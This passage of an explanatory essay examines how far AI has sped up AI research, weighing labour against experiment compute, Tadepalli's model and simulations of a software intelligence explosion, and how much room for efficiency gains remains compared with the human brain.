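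Methods depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute does not grow any faster, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the speed takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which makes the next ones harder to find. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, labour would have to be about ten times what it would be without AI.

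Anthropic employees informally report about a 12-fold uplift, close to Cotra's figure, but people may judge their own productivity badly. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a true fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered even fourfold very unlikely for the AI systems Anthropic had then.

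### How much of the speed-up comes from research compute

Tadepalli's reply to METR offers an explanation that requires a much smaller increase in labour. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives their company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input.

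By Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, with labour accounting for 55 percent of the speed-up and compute for 45 percent, measured in logarithms. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and argues that this supports rules that restrict research compute.

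This conclusion assumes that Anthropic could get enough extra compute quickly without paying much more per unit. Chips are scarce, and chips used for experiments cannot be used to serve customers at the same time. If Anthropic could not expand its research compute that fast, AI labour deserves more of the credit.

The disagreement matters for what happens if compute becomes scarce. In the example where both inputs doubled, doubling labour alone would have made progress only 1.46 times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same assessment, arguing that only labour growth accelerated, so the doubling in pace shows that a shortage of experiments is not yet holding research back. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, that inference fails. The published evidence doesn't settle the question, because nobody outside Anthropic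 can see how its research compute has changed. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, but that figure also covers training and serving customers.

Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and progress could slow if many improvements appear only at larger training scales. But even without a self-sustaining acceleration, Davidson expects progress to be two to three times as fast once research is fully automated.

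Research could also run short of good ideas. Researchers can work much faster if AI writes the code, runs the tests and finds the errors. But if AI cannot choose good ideas, human judgement will eventually limit the pace of research.

### When progress could sustain itself

Tadepalli's October paper examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and two things have to improve:

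- capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do
- efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research effort could not exceed

human staff / (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the effort of the human staff when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent.

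If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared among them. Chips that can do the work of 1,000 researchers can at most double the output of a company with 1,000 human researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

#### The two conditions

For progress to sustain itself, both of these returns must be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

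capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

All the growth rates are continuous. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of cumulative research (0.86) gives an efficiency return of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That gain is barely enough to support the next doubling. Tadepalli pooled four estimates to get the 0.92. The main one is the roughly threefold yearly fall in required computation that *The Price of Progress* inferred from the prices of open-weight models.

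Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best models' horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculated that with each doubling, models can automate about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more training compute, the capability return is about 3.5.

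Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| What improves fast enough | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both capability and efficiency | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

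Other estimates of the efficiency return are close to the threshold. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli notes that this figure comes from computer vision.

#### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is compute for experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the main potential bottlenecks. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. If research compute has grown fourfold a year alongside staff, total research effort has grown faster than staff alone, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.84. If research compute then stopped growing, better AI could increase only the labour part of the formula, which lowers the return to about 0.46. Efficiency would then have to improve more than twice as fast to keep progress accelerating.

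Scale-dependent methods cause a similar problem, because their savings would stop growing if training compute were fixed. One of Tadepalli's four estimates counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale. It comes to 9 percent a year, which by itself would give an efficiency return of about 0.1. That estimate is probably too low for current models because it leaves out better data and everything after pretraining, but it shows how much the result depends on which gains would continue without more compute.

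The model could also be too pessimistic. It counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain on that one task, whereas some forecasters expect it to transform the whole process. It also assumes that AI never automates research completely. But the omission of experiment compute seems the more serious problem, so the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute is probably below the estimated 49 percent. Progress could still speed up for years while companies keep adding compute.

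### How much room is left

Even rapid research would bring little further improvement if models were already close to the best possible efficiency. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of computation for general intelligence, so researchers often use the human brain for comparison.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. A person reaches the age of about 32 after 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying the two gives

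10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

for everything the brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If they took just under that, training could become about 100 times as efficient before it matched the brain. At threefold a year, this would take a little over four years.

The comparison assumes that a trained model is roughly equivalent to an educated adult, but a model knows far more facts and can write in dozens of languages, while an adult learns new tasks from far fewer examples. Carlsmith's estimate is also very uncertain. Both 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second are plausible by Carlsmith's methods, so the total could be 10²², which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, or 10²⁶, which leaves almost none.

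Another objection is that a baby does not start from scratch. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and counting that as training would make the brain look far less efficient. But a child inherits only the result of that process. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, so it can't store much of what an adult knows. It could still contain very good rules for learning, and AI developers would have to discover equivalent ones.

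People also learn from much less language than AI models do. Someone who listened to nonstop speech for 32 years, at 150 words a minute, would hear about 3.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training used 33 trillion, about 10,000 times as many. This suggests that training methods could get much more from each token, although people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions.

A machine can do some of the brain's work with much less arithmetic than the brain is thought to use. At the speed of normal speech, DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations a second, some 3,000 times fewer than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The tasks are not equal, because the brain also has to see, move and keep the body alive. Still, the brain is not a lower limit on computation, and treating it as one would repeat the mistake of the engineers who took the limits of one steam engine design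 for limits of nature.

Davidson and Houlden allow for much more improvement. They assume that once AI can do all AI research, software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about those limits. Some abilities, such as recalling facts, have less room to improve because a model can store only a few bits of factual knowledge per parameter. But even the low end of the range, a millionfold gain, would take more than 12 years if efficiency tripled every year. The supply of researchers and computing power will probably limit AI efficiency over the next few years before any ultimate limit does, unless progress becomes much faster or the brain estimate is far too low.
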